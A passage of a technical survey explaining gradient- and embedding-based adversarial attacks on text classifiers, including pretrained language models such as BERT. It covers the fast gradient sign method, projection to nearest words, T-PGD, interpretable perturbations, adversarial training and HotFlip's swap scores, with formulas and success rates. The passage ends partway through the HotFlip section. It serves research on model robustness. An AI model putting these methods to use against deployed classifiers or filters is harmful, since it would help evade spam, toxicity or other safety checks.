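# Gradient-based and embedding-based adversarial attacks on text classifiers, and their adaptation to generative language models

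## What an adversarial example is for a text classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong although a person would not. A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "spam" or "legitimate" to an email, or "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Many attacks on text classifiers use the gradient, the set of derivatives that measure how fast the model's output changes with each part of its input. The technique comes from work on images, where it is simple. It cannot be applied directly to text, because text consists of separate symbols, so researchers have had to adapt it, first for classifiers and later for models that generate text.

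Researchers studied this problem before work on neural networks made it well known. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter adds up a weight for each feature of a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer, who is assumed to know every weight, looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and gives up if that cost exceeds the value of a delivered message. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the weights and tested two filters trained on Hotmail messages. Without feedback from the filter, a spammer could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer that are common in ordinary English and rare in spam. With feedback from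 test messages, 30 words were enough. Adding random dictionary words made matters worse for the spammer, probably because so much spam already contained them. These attacks leave the sales pitch intact, so a human reader still sees spam.

### From a sentence to a loss

A model that labels film reviews positive or negative might receive the sentence "the plot is thin but the acting is superb". The model's software first splits the sentence into tokens, which can be characters, words or pieces of words. In this illustration, each of the nine words is one token and the vocabulary holds 30,000 tokens. Each token corresponds to a one-hot vector $x_i$, a list of 30,000 numbers with a 1 at that token's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The model multiplies this vector by a table $E$, which has one row per vocabulary entry, to get the matching row, $e_i = E^\top x_i$. That row is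 the token's embedding, a list of numbers (here 300) that represents the token in the model. The sentence is now a block of 9 × 300 = 2,700 real numbers, and the rest of the model does ordinary arithmetic on them.

The classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. If the logits are 0.5 for "negative" and 2.5 for "positive", softmax gives "positive" a probability of about 0.88. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, $J(x, y) = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label $y$. If "positive" is correct, the loss in this example is about 0.13. The loss grows without limit as $p_y$ falls towards zero.

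Training differentiates $J$ with respect to the model's parameters and adjusts them to reduce the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and differentiates with respect to the input. For token $i$, the result is $g_i = \partial J / \partial e_i$, a list of 300 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that coordinate of the embedding increased slightly. One backward pass computes all 2,700 of these numbers for the sentence. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the token's one-hot vector is $E g_i$, which has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, including the 29,999 that are not at that position.

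### The attack as an optimisation problem

An attacker wants an altered text $x'$ that the model mislabels and that stays close to the original $x$. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, state this in the form that most of the literature shares:

$$\min_{x'} \ \ell(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(x, x') \le \epsilon .$$

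Here $\ell$ is the adversarial loss, the quantity the attacker optimises, written so that a smaller value means the model is closer to the error. The function $\rho$ measures how far $x'$ has moved from $x$, and $\epsilon$ is the most the attacker may move. This is the hard form, since no text beyond the limit counts. The penalty form puts both quantities into one sum:

$$\min_{x'} \ \ell(x', y) + \lambda\, \rho(x, x') .$$

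The constant $\lambda > 0$ sets how heavily changes to the text are penalized. If it is too low, the attack succeeds but mangles the text, and if it is too high, the text hardly changes. Gradient descent can optimize this version directly, provided that $\rho$ is differentiable. Other authors look for the smallest change that causes the error, as Dalvi and colleagues did with the spammer's costs, which involves the same trade-off.

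It remains to choose $\ell$. One could take the negative of the training loss, but a common choice is the margin loss, which works on the logits. Writing $\phi_k$ for the logit of label $k$ on the altered text,

$$\ell_{\text{margin}} = \max\Big(\phi_y - \max_{k \ne y} \phi_k + \kappa,\ 0\Big).$$

The bracket compares the correct label's logit with the highest logit among the other labels. With the logits above and $\kappa = 1$, the loss is 2.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 3. It reaches zero once "negative" leads "positive" by 1 and stays there as the lead grows, so in the penalty form only the distance term is then left to minimise.

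The case for logits over probabilities rests on an experiment with images. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven losses on handwritten digits, using randomly chosen wrong labels as targets. A margin computed on probabilities found an adversarial image in 44% to 74% of cases, depending on how the attack kept pixel values within their legal range. The same margin computed on logits succeeded every time, as did cross-entropy, but cross-entropy made changes about a fifth to a quarter larger. The paper's text ranks cross-entropy last of the seven, although its own table shows three other losses failing on many images. Probabilities work less well because softmax flattens out when a model is confident. Near the original image the gradient of the cross-entropy objective averaged about $2^{-20}$, against $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial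 image, so no single weighting of loss against distance suits the whole path between the two images. The logits change almost linearly along the same path.

### What the attacker wants and knows

The margin loss above is for an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for one particular label $t$, and its loss is $\max(\max_{k \ne t} \phi_k - \phi_t + \kappa,\ 0)$, which is zero only when the score for $t$ exceeds every other label's score by at least $\kappa$. The two kinds of attack are the same when there are only two labels, but they can differ considerably when there are more, because an untargeted attacker can choose whichever wrong label is nearest.

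Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they assume. White-box attackers can read the model's parameters and gradients. Black-box attackers see only its outputs, which may be a probability for every label or, in the hardest case, only the chosen label. Dalvi's spammer has white-box access, while Lowd and Meek's does not. Carlini and Wagner defend the white-box assumption as realistic because someone who can only query a model can train a substitute on its outputs, attack the substitute, and try the result on the original. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was built on.

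The white-box setting is also more informative for testing a model. A successful attack puts an upper bound on the model's robustness, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was weak.

### Why the image method does not carry over

For images, one equation is enough. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method:

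$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the list of pixel values, and no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, the most damaging permitted change would move every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, which is given by the sign of the gradient. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a targeted version that subtracts instead, stepping down the gradient of the loss for the desired label. Each version requires one backward pass.

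Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this crude step works because networks behave almost linearly and images have very many pixels. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the step shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. In their 2014 experiments, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.25$, a simple softmax classifier mislabelled 99.9% of altered handwritten digits, and a stronger network mislabelled 89.4%. A step of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, changed the label that Google's GoogLeNet network gave to a photograph of a panda.

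An attacker can apply the same equation to the 2,700 embedding numbers of the film review, but the result is not a sentence. Only 30,000 points in the embedding space correspond to tokens, and a small step from one of them almost never lands on another. Changing the one-hot vectors directly is no better, since a vector with 0.9 in one place and 0.1 in another is not a word either. Images are discrete too, since a stored pixel takes one of 256 values, and Carlini and Wagner had to round their optimised images to the nearest allowed values. But those values are so close together that rounding weakened the attack only slightly, and a short search over single pixels repaired the damage every time. A word like "superb" has no neighbouring words that close to it.

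The other difficulty is measuring how much a text has changed. For images, researchers use the largest change to any pixel, or the Euclidean distance, as a rough stand-in for what a person would notice. No comparable measure exists for text. The number of edits is a poor measure because, as Guo and colleagues point out, inserting the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Distance between embeddings is also unreliable, since words with opposite meanings, such as "fast" and "slow", occur in similar contexts and often lie close together. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, add that readers notice small changes to text far more easily than small changes to pixels, and that a spelling or grammar checker may catch changes to text before it reaches the model.

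Two different texts are never completely indistinguishable, so attackers aim for similarity instead. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for an open-source library of attacks on natural language processing (NLP) models, sorts attacks by the kind of similarity they aim for. Some keep the text looking the same apart from a few altered characters that could pass for typing errors. Others try to keep its meaning by using synonyms or paraphrase. Researchers disagree about what counts as preserved meaning, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which standard the attacker applied.

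The choice of words is also a very large one. Let an attacker replace exactly 3 tokens in a 20-token sentence, with the same vocabulary of 30,000. There are 1,140 ways to choose the three positions, and each position can take 29,999 other tokens:

$$\binom{20}{3} \times 29{,}999^3 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{16}.$$

A computer checking a million candidates a second would need nearly a thousand years to get through them all. Excluding nonsensical candidates removes most of them, but it requires a way to recognise nonsense.

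### The parts of an attack

Published attacks avoid the exhaustive search in many ways, and a good number of them differ from one another in only one component. *TextAttack* (2020), the paper that introduced the library, describes an attack by its goal, the changes it can make, the constraints on those changes, and its search method. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, survey the field on the same plan. For attacks that use gradients a slightly different division is handier, because the gradient usually does its work in the scoring of candidates, which that plan treats as a detail of the search:

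- The loss defines the error that the attacker wants, for instance a margin loss on the logits. Against a model that generates text it has to be a loss over output text.
- The proposal of changes determines which altered texts are candidates at all: any token in any position, only synonyms, only likely typing errors. Constraints on grammar or meaning belong here, as filters. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), a benchmark of search algorithms, defines the search space in this way, as the texts that the permitted changes can produce and the constraints let through.
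- Scoring estimates how much each candidate would improve the loss. Running the model on every candidate gives exact answers slowly. The gradient gives approximate answers for all single-token swaps after one backward pass, and they are reliable only so far as the loss is close to linear over the distance between two words.
- The search decides what to do with the scores. A greedy search makes the best single change, then looks for the next. A beam search keeps several partly altered texts in play at once, and a genetic algorithm recombines them.

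These parts can be combined. Roth and colleagues describe an attack on translation systems that uses the gradient to shortlist candidates and then runs the model only on those, which keeps most of the speed and corrects many of the errors. In the old spam filters, the gradient gave exact scores. The filter's score was a sum of weights, so the gradient with respect to a word was that word's weight, whatever else the message contained. In a neural network, the effect of one swap depends on the surrounding words, so the old scores are out of date after each change.

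### Datasets and success rates

A handful of public datasets recur in the experiments:

- AG News contains news articles under four topics: world, sport, business, and science and technology.
- SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains single sentences from film reviews with labels for sentiment.
- IMDB contains whole film reviews, often hundreds of words long, each positive or negative.
- SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, contains pairs of sentences; the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.
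- SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains questions about passages from Wikipedia; the model has to mark the words in the passage that answer the question.

Some text classification datasets are harder to attack than others. A long IMDB review has hundreds of words that an attacker can change, and a reader may overlook a few odd ones. In an SNLI sentence pair, changing a single noun can change the correct label. The model's new label may then be right, in which case the attack has failed.

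Researchers report either the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack produces the intended error, or the accuracy under attack, which is the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly. TextAttack gives an example with 200 film reviews and a small recurrent network. The network mislabelled 43 of the original reviews, so only the other 157 were attacked. The attack, which alters characters within words, succeeded on 128 of them, a success rate of 81.5%. Accuracy over all 200 reviews fell from 78.5% to 14.5%. The successful attacks changed an average of 15.5% of the words, or about three of the nineteen words in a typical review from that set, and needed an average of 32.7 queries to the model.

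## Changing embeddings and mapping them back to words

A gradient step on a sentence's embeddings produces vectors that match no token. Several early attacks on neural text classifiers used this step, or only computed its direction, and then searched the vocabulary for words close to the result. This search is the hard part, and the attacks lose most of their strength in it.

### Choosing a word by the signs of the gradient

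Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, made one of the first such attacks. Their target was a recurrent neural network, the standard type of model for text at the time, which reads one word after another and carries a state $h$ forward from each word to the next:

$$h^{(t)} = \phi\big(h^{(t-1)}, x^{(t)}\big).$$

The function $\phi$ contains the network's weights and is the same at every word. Drawn as a diagram, the network has a loop in it, and the chain rule works only on computations without loops. Papernot and colleagues removed the loop by unfolding the network, which means writing out a separate copy of $\phi$ for each word. A three-word text becomes

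$$h^{(3)} = \phi\Big(\phi\big(\phi(h^{(0)}, x^{(1)}), x^{(2)}\big), x^{(3)}\Big),$$

an ordinary nested function that the attacker can differentiate with respect to every word.

The Jacobian is a table of the derivatives of each output with respect to each input. An attack on a two-label classifier needs only one column, because lowering the probability of one label raises that of the other. For word $i$, this column contains a list $J_i$ of the rates at which the current label's logit changes as each embedding coordinate increases.

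On an image, the attacker would now subtract a small multiple of these numbers. Here only 10,000 points in the space are words, so the attack searches all of them for the one that lies most nearly in the right direction, judged by signs alone:

$$x_i' = \arg\min_{z \in D} \big\| \operatorname{sgn}(x_i - z) - \operatorname{sgn}(J_i) \big\| .$$

$D$ is the set of embeddings in the dictionary. In coordinates where $J_i$ is positive, a larger value supports the current label, so a good replacement $z$ has a smaller value there, which makes $x_i - z$ positive too. The attacker replaces the word, checks the label, and repeats this with other words until the label changes.

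The rule matches signs and ignores distance, although the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) describes it as a search for the closest word embedding. A distant word is therefore as good as a nearby one if its signs match, and a coordinate that hardly affects the logit counts as much as one that dominates it. The published pseudocode does not specify how to pick the next word, and it uses the Jacobian of the original text throughout, even after words have changed.

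The rule is crude, but it was enough to defeat the classifier in the experiment, an LSTM (long short-term memory network). This is a recurrent network with a memory cell that helps it retain information over many words. The classifier used embeddings of 128 numbers and was trained on a little over 2,000 film reviews. The reviews averaged 71.06 words, and the attack changed the label of all 2,000 training reviews by replacing an average of 9.18 words per review. In the paper's example, replacing the first word of "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" with "Excellent" makes the classifier mislabel the sentence.

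The 100% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the paper reports attacks only on reviews that the classifier had trained on. Before the attack, the classifier labelled every training review correctly but only 78.21% of the 500 test reviews, a clear sign of overfitting. The method also does nothing to preserve grammar or meaning. A reader would still take the "Excellent" sentence for a complaint, though a garbled one, but nine such words in a 71-word review could change that. The paper includes no tests with readers.

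The same paper contains an early attempt to control a whole sequence of outputs instead of a single label. The attack, demonstrated on synthetic sequences of numbers, alters only the input steps that have large derivatives for the outputs being targeted and small ones for the rest. The paper shows one example and gives no success rate.

### Stepping through the embedding space and projecting

A more literal translation of the image method takes the full gradient step, then projects each perturbed vector onto the embedding of the nearest token. Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, combined this projection with two image attacks: a fast gradient method like the one Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, and DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest point at which the model's label would change. They evaluated the results with Word Mover's Distance,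 the least total distance needed to move the words of one text through the embedding space onto the words of the other. On IMDB and two sets of Reuters newswires, they reported altered texts that differed from the originals by only a few words, and in many cases by just one. But they withdrew the paper two days after posting it, with a note that it "lacks some crucial details" and that a full version would follow, so its claims are weak evidence.

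If a step in embedding space is too small, projecting to the nearest word undoes it, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let the vocabulary contain "good" at (1, 0), "fine" at (1.5, 0.5) and "film" at (−1, 2), and let the gradient of the loss at "good" be (0.2, 1.0). A step of length 0.3 along the gradient leads from "good" to about (1.06, 0.29). That point is 0.30 from "good" and 0.49 from "fine", so projection returns "good" and the text does not change. Repeating the step from the projected word gives the same result, because the gradient at "good" is the same as before. The step must be longer than about 0.425 to end nearer to "fine" than to "good".

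The gradient also predicts how much the loss will rise, as the dot product of the gradient with the displacement. The prediction for the perturbed vector can differ greatly from the prediction for the word that replaces it:

| Length of step | Point reached | Nearest word | Predicted rise in loss at the point | Predicted rise at the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (1.06, 0.29) | good | 0.31 | 0 |
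| 0.6 | (1.12, 0.59) | fine | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 2.0 | (1.39, 1.96) | fine | 2.04 | 0.60 |
| 4.0 | (1.78, 3.92) | film | 4.08 | 1.60 |

The difference between the last two columns is the discretisation gap. It is almost zero for a step of 0.6, which happens to end close to "fine". For a step of 2.0, the attacker appears to have found a large rise in the loss, but projection removes 70% of it. A step of 4.0 reaches "film", which makes no sense where an adjective should be, and the linear prediction is of little use over that distance.

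The condition for leaving the original word has a simple form. If the word $z$ lies at a distance $\|z - x\|$ from the original $x$, and $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the direction from $x$ to $z$, the step has to be longer than

$$\frac{\|z - x\|}{2\cos\theta}$$

before $z$ is nearer than $x$, and some other word may be nearer still. For "fine" the distance is 0.71 and the cosine 0.83, which gives 0.425. Real embedding spaces are much less favourable, since they have hundreds of dimensions and most directions in them are almost at right angles to one another. In 300 dimensions the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.06, and the best of 30,000 random directions would reach only about 0.24. At 0.24, the step must be about twice as long as the distance to the word. Moving to that word then produces about a quarter of the predicted rise that a step of the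 same length along the gradient would have produced. Word embeddings are not random, so these numbers are only a guide, but they do suggest that both problems get worse with more dimensions.

### Measured against other edits

*TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) provides the best comparison of projection with another method. It implements projection attacks as baselines for its own attack, TextBugger, which uses gradients only to find the words that matter most to the classifier. For each of those words, TextBugger tries five edits: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two adjacent letters, replacing a letter with a similar-looking one or a neighbour on the keyboard, and replacing the whole word with a near neighbour from a separate set of embeddings. It then runs the classifier on the candidates and keeps the one that most lowers confidence in the correct label. The attack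 fails if the text's similarity to the original, measured with a sentence-encoding model, falls too low.

Li and colleagues attacked three classifiers, trained on IMDB or on MR, a collection of short film-review snippets. In the random baseline they modified 10% of the words, chosen without regard to the model. The success rates were:

| Dataset | Classifier | Random words | Gradient sign and projection | DeepFool and projection | TextBugger |
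|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Logistic regression | 2.1% | 32.4% | 35.2% | 92.7% |
| MR | Convolutional network | 1.5% | 25.7% | 28.5% | 85.1% |
| MR | LSTM | 1.8% | 25.0% | 24.4% | 80.2% |
| IMDB | Logistic regression | 2.7% | 41.1% | 30.0% | 95.2% |
| IMDB | Convolutional network | 1.3% | 36.2% | 23.9% | 90.5% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 0.8% | 31.5% | 26.3% | 86.7% |

On a dataset of toxic comments, the projection attacks succeeded in 26% to 34% of cases and TextBugger in 83% to 95%. Random changes almost never succeeded, so the gradient helps considerably even after projection.

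The gradient sign method shifts the embedding of every word in the text, but in the same results only 4% to 11% of the words were different after projection. Projection mapped the rest back to the original words, which fits the two-dimensional example.

It is harder to say how much of TextBugger's lead comes from avoiding projection, because it also benefits from misspellings. A classifier with a fixed dictionary treats a misspelt word as unknown, so one wrong letter can remove the word's meaning for the model while a reader barely notices. The projection attacks cannot use misspellings. In further tests on sentiment classifiers from Google, IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, Li and colleagues passed the altered IMDB reviews through a spelling checker. TextBugger's success rates fell from 70–100% to 21–32%. These were black-box tests on 2018 systems, so the results are not directly comparable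 with those in the table, but they leave little doubt that much of TextBugger's success depended on misspellings.

When people labelled a sample of film reviews and toxic comments altered by TextBugger, they gave 94.9% of them their original label, compared with 95.5% of the unaltered texts. Replacing whole words required more care. TextBugger reports that in word2vec, a common set of embeddings, "better" is among the words closest to "worst", so projection to the nearest word could swap one for the other.

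### Accumulating small steps

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, changed both halves of the procedure. Their attack, T-PGD, adapts projected gradient descent, an image attack that takes many small steps instead of one large one. ("Projected" here means that the total perturbation is kept within a limit, not that vectors are mapped to the nearest tokens.) T-PGD still turns its vectors into text after every step, but it starts the next step from the perturbed vectors instead of that text, so small steps add up. In the example above, if the gradient stayed the same, a second step of 0.3 would bring the total to 0.6 and "fine" would appear. PEZ, a later method for finding prompts, keeps a copy of its vectors that has not been mapped to tokens for the same reason.

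The other change is in how the vectors become words. T-PGD passes the perturbed embeddings through several layers of BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in masked words. It then applies the linear layer that BERT uses to predict masked words, which scores every token in the vocabulary at each position. By that stage the vector at each position also carries information about the surrounding words, so the choice of word depends on its context, whereas nearest-neighbour projection handles each position separately.

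The gradients come from a BERT classifier that the attacker has trained, called the proxy. The model under attack, the victim, reveals only its chosen label. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Mask one random word, convert the text to embeddings, and add a little random noise.
2. Decode the perturbed vectors into a candidate text and score its similarity to the original.
3. If the candidate is new and more similar to the original than any earlier one, submit it to the victim. Stop if the victim mislabels it, the similarity is high enough, and no word is an antonym of the one it replaces.
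4. Otherwise, update the perturbation $\delta$ using the proxy's gradient and return to the decoding step.

The update is

$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{Proj}_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\left(\delta + \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_\delta L}{\|\nabla_\delta L\|}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the length of a step and the operator Proj enforces the limit $\epsilon$ on the perturbation as a whole. The loss is $L = L_1 + \beta L_2$. Here $L_1$ is the proxy's classification loss, which the attack tries to increase. $L_2$ measures how badly the decoder reconstructs the original text, and $\beta$ is negative, so a poor reconstruction counts against the attack.

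Yuan and colleagues tested T-PGD against four pretrained language models (BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet) on three datasets: SST-2, the two-label version of SST; AG News; and MNLI, which contains sentence pairs like those in SNLI. They drew 1,000 texts from each dataset that the victim models classified correctly. T-PGD's success rate was between 93.6% and 99.3% in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. BERT-Attack, a rival method that replaces words with BERT's own predictions and has access to the victim's probabilities, trailed by between almost zero and 17 percentage points. The figures come from a single run, so the smaller differences mean little.

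These results are far better than those of one-step projection, although nobody ran the two methods on the same models. Only part of the improvement comes from the gradient. The attack on SST-2 still succeeded in 47% to 57% of cases when random noise of the same mean and variance replaced the gradient. Decoding slightly perturbed vectors and trying the results on the victim model is evidently a fair attack by itself, and the gradient adds 38 to 50 percentage points to its success rate.

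The attack's success also depends on repeatedly querying the target model. Only 45.3% of texts crafted against BERT transferred to RoBERTa, compared with a success rate of 94.8% when the attack could query RoBERTa while crafting them. Against XLNet on SST-2, the attack needed an average of 211 queries and changed 14.8% of the words. The proxy's training data made less difference. Against BERT, the success rate was 97.0% with a proxy trained on SST-2, 96.4% with one trained on Amazon reviews, and 93.3% with one trained on IMDB.

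The reconstruction term improves the quality of the adversarial text but lowers the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack on SST-2 succeeded every time against three of the four models and 99.4% of the time against XLNet. However, the similarity score for the texts aimed at BERT fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, grew from 344 to 876. Some discretisation gap therefore remains even here, but the attacker can choose whether it reduces the success rate or the readability of the text.

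Three human judges then labelled 100 original SST-2 sentences, 100 altered by BERT-Attack and 100 altered by T-PGD. They agreed with the dataset's label for 92% of the originals, 68% of the T-PGD sentences and 48% of the BERT-Attack sentences. Guessing between the two labels would produce about 50%. Even with T-PGD, the edits may have changed the correct label in a large share of the reported successes on this dataset, in which case the classifier made no error. Some of the published examples have other problems. In one news item, for instance, the attack replaced "ipod owners" with "dar norman".

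### Directions that point at words

It is also possible to restrict the perturbation before taking the step. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, build each perturbation out of directions that lead to actual words. For a word with embedding $w$, the direction towards word $k$ of the vocabulary is the unit vector

$$d_k = \frac{w_k - w}{\|w_k - w\|},$$

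and the perturbation is a weighted sum of such directions, $r = \sum_k \alpha_k d_k$. Instead of asking how the loss changes with each coordinate of the embedding, the method asks how it changes with each weight $\alpha_k$, and sets the weights in proportion to the answers:

$$\alpha = \epsilon\, \frac{\nabla_\alpha \ell}{\|\nabla_\alpha \ell\|}.$$

In the formula, $\ell$ is the classifier's training loss, and the norm covers the weights for all words in the text. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to $\alpha_k$ is the dot product of the ordinary gradient with $d_k$. In the example, it is 0.85 for "fine" and 0.57 for "film". The weights therefore rank the possible substitutions, with "fine" at the top, so a researcher can see which replacement the perturbation most resembles, which isn't possible with an unrestricted perturbation.

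The restriction is loose because a weighted sum of directions towards words does not have to point at a word. In two dimensions, for example, the directions towards "fine" and "film" are at right angles, and their weighted sum is exactly the original gradient direction, so the method changes only how the step is described. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words and 300 dimensions, the directions will normally span the whole space, so any perturbation is possible. In practice, Sato and colleagues use only the directions to each word's ten nearest neighbours, because computing directions between all pairs of words would be too slow. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) points out that each perturbation then has to lie in the subspace that those few directions span.

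The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) judged the resulting texts more readable than those of an embedding attack that used Word Mover's Distance, apparently the one by Gong and colleagues, but it did not measure readability. Sato and colleagues used the perturbations mainly to train better classifiers for sentiment classification and grammatical error detection, rather than to fool existing ones. They reported that the restriction maintained or improved performance on those tasks.

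### Perturbed embeddings as a training method

For training, there is no need to return to words at all. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, had introduced the unrestricted version that Sato's group modified. With $s$ for all the embeddings of a text joined into one long vector, they compute

$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\epsilon\, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s; \hat\theta),$$

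where $y$ is the correct label and $\hat\theta$ the model's current parameters, held fixed during this calculation. This is the step that lowers the probability of the correct label fastest. Unlike in the fast gradient sign method, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so coordinates with larger derivatives move further. The training procedure then adds the loss on the perturbed text to the ordinary loss:

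$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid s_n + r_{\text{adv},n}; \theta).$$

A model could learn embeddings so large that a perturbation of fixed length would hardly matter. Rescaling the embeddings to a mean of zero and a variance of one, with each word weighted by its frequency, prevents this.

They also tested virtual adversarial training, a variant that needs no labels. It finds the small perturbation that most changes the model's output probabilities, then trains the model to give nearly the same output with and without it. The model can therefore learn from IMDB's 50,000 unlabelled reviews as well as its 25,000 labelled ones.

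The baseline, an LSTM first trained as a language model, misclassified 7.39% of the 25,000 IMDB test reviews. Virtual adversarial training reduced this to 5.91%, about 370 fewer mistakes, and matched the best published result of the time. Adversarial training with labels also beat the baseline, although it began to overfit later in training. Random noise worked less well than any of the adversarial versions, because in a space with so many dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to the gradient and barely changes the loss. In the baseline model and the ones trained with noise, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in the embedding space. The paper reports that adversarial training improved the embeddings.

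Miyato and colleagues propose the method purely as a regulariser, to make the classifier smoother so that it generalises better to ordinary text. They explicitly say it is not a defence against an attacker. A perturbed embedding corresponds to no word, and an attacker who supplies text presumably has no access to the embedding layer, so could not make the perturbations used in training.

The distances support their caution. The IMDB model used embeddings of 256 numbers, so with the rescaling described above, two words drawn at random from the reviews would typically lie about $\sqrt{2 \times 256} \approx 23$ apart. In their experiments, a perturbation with a total length of 5 across a whole review worked well. A synonym may be much closer than 23, but an attacker who swaps a few words will often jump well outside the region in which training has made the model stable. In the two-dimensional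 example, training a model to resist steps of 0.3 around "good" does not specifically prepare it for "fine", which is 0.71 away.

Embedding perturbations have remained attractive for training because they take little compute. *TAVAT* (2020), a later method of this type, argues that perturbing a model's vectors is more efficient than generating adversarial texts for it to train on. To test whether training on perturbed embeddings is good enough, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared it with training on real edits found by HotFlip, their method of scoring character and word swaps with the gradient.

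## Using the gradient to score character and word swaps

An attacker can use the gradient to estimate how much each existing token would raise the loss if it replaced the one now in the text. Projection takes the gradient step first and then looks for a word, whereas this method starts from existing tokens, so every candidate is a valid text from the start. HotFlip made this approach standard. Another group had already used gradients that year to find the words that matter most to a classifier, but they edited the text by hand.

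### Influential phrases, edited by hand

In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) first tried the fast gradient sign method on a classifier that reads text one character at a time. The classifier sorts short descriptions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, into 14 classes such as Company, Building and Film. The method changed the predicted class of a text about a motorcycle, but it replaced the spaces with stray letters and made the text unreadable. Changing only the characters with the largest gradients still visibly damaged the sentence.

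They therefore used the gradient only to decide which phrases mattered. For each training text, they computed the derivative of the loss with respect to every entry of every character's one-hot vector and marked the 50 characters with the largest values. A word with at least three marked characters counted as "hot", and adjacent hot words formed a phrase. The most frequent of these phrases in each class were candidates for insertion; for Building, the top three were "historic", "building" and "church". They ran the same calculation on the text under attack to find where to make the edits.

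A person then edited the text. Inserting the word "historic" into a description of the Uganda Securities Exchange changed the label from Company, at 99.7% confidence, to Building, at 88.6%. When one word was not enough, Liang and colleagues added a true statement containing several suitable phrases, or an invented one that would be hard to disprove. They also used common misspellings and deleted inessential words. Deletion alone rarely changed the label. For example, removing "British" from a text about a television series only lowered the confidence in Film from 95.5% to 60.5%.

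The paper lists 26 successful attacks, each aimed at a chosen class, with an average of 2.5 insertions, 1.0 misspellings and 0.6 deletions. In a test with 23 students, they classified 94.8% of the altered texts correctly, against 94.2% of the originals, and spotted only 12 of 594 changes. But each altered text took about 15 minutes to make, and a person who can keep trying will usually find changes that work. The gradient was also not essential, since blanking out one word at a time and checking the classifier's confidence identified about 80% of the same phrases in slightly less computing time.

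### The score of a single swap

The size of a gradient shows where a classifier's output is sensitive to changes in the text, but not which changes to make. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses one formula to choose both the position and the replacement.

The formula uses the gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors, which has an entry for every symbol at every position, including symbols not in the text. Software usually finds an embedding by table lookup, which cannot be differentiated. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT* that multiplying the one-hot vector by the embedding matrix is equivalent and differentiable.

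Changing the token at position $i$ from $a$ to $b$ turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. As a vector, the change is

$$v_{i,b} = (0, \ldots, \underbrace{-1}_{a}, \ldots, \underbrace{+1}_{b}, \ldots, 0)$$

in the block for position $i$, with zeros in every other block. The directional derivative of the loss along this vector estimates how much the swap will raise the loss:

$$\nabla_x J^\top v_{i,b} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} .$$

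This is the swap score. HotFlip computes it for every position and every symbol and picks the largest:

$$\max_{i,\,b} \left( \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} \right).$$

One forward pass and one backward pass supply all the derivatives, and the rest is subtraction.

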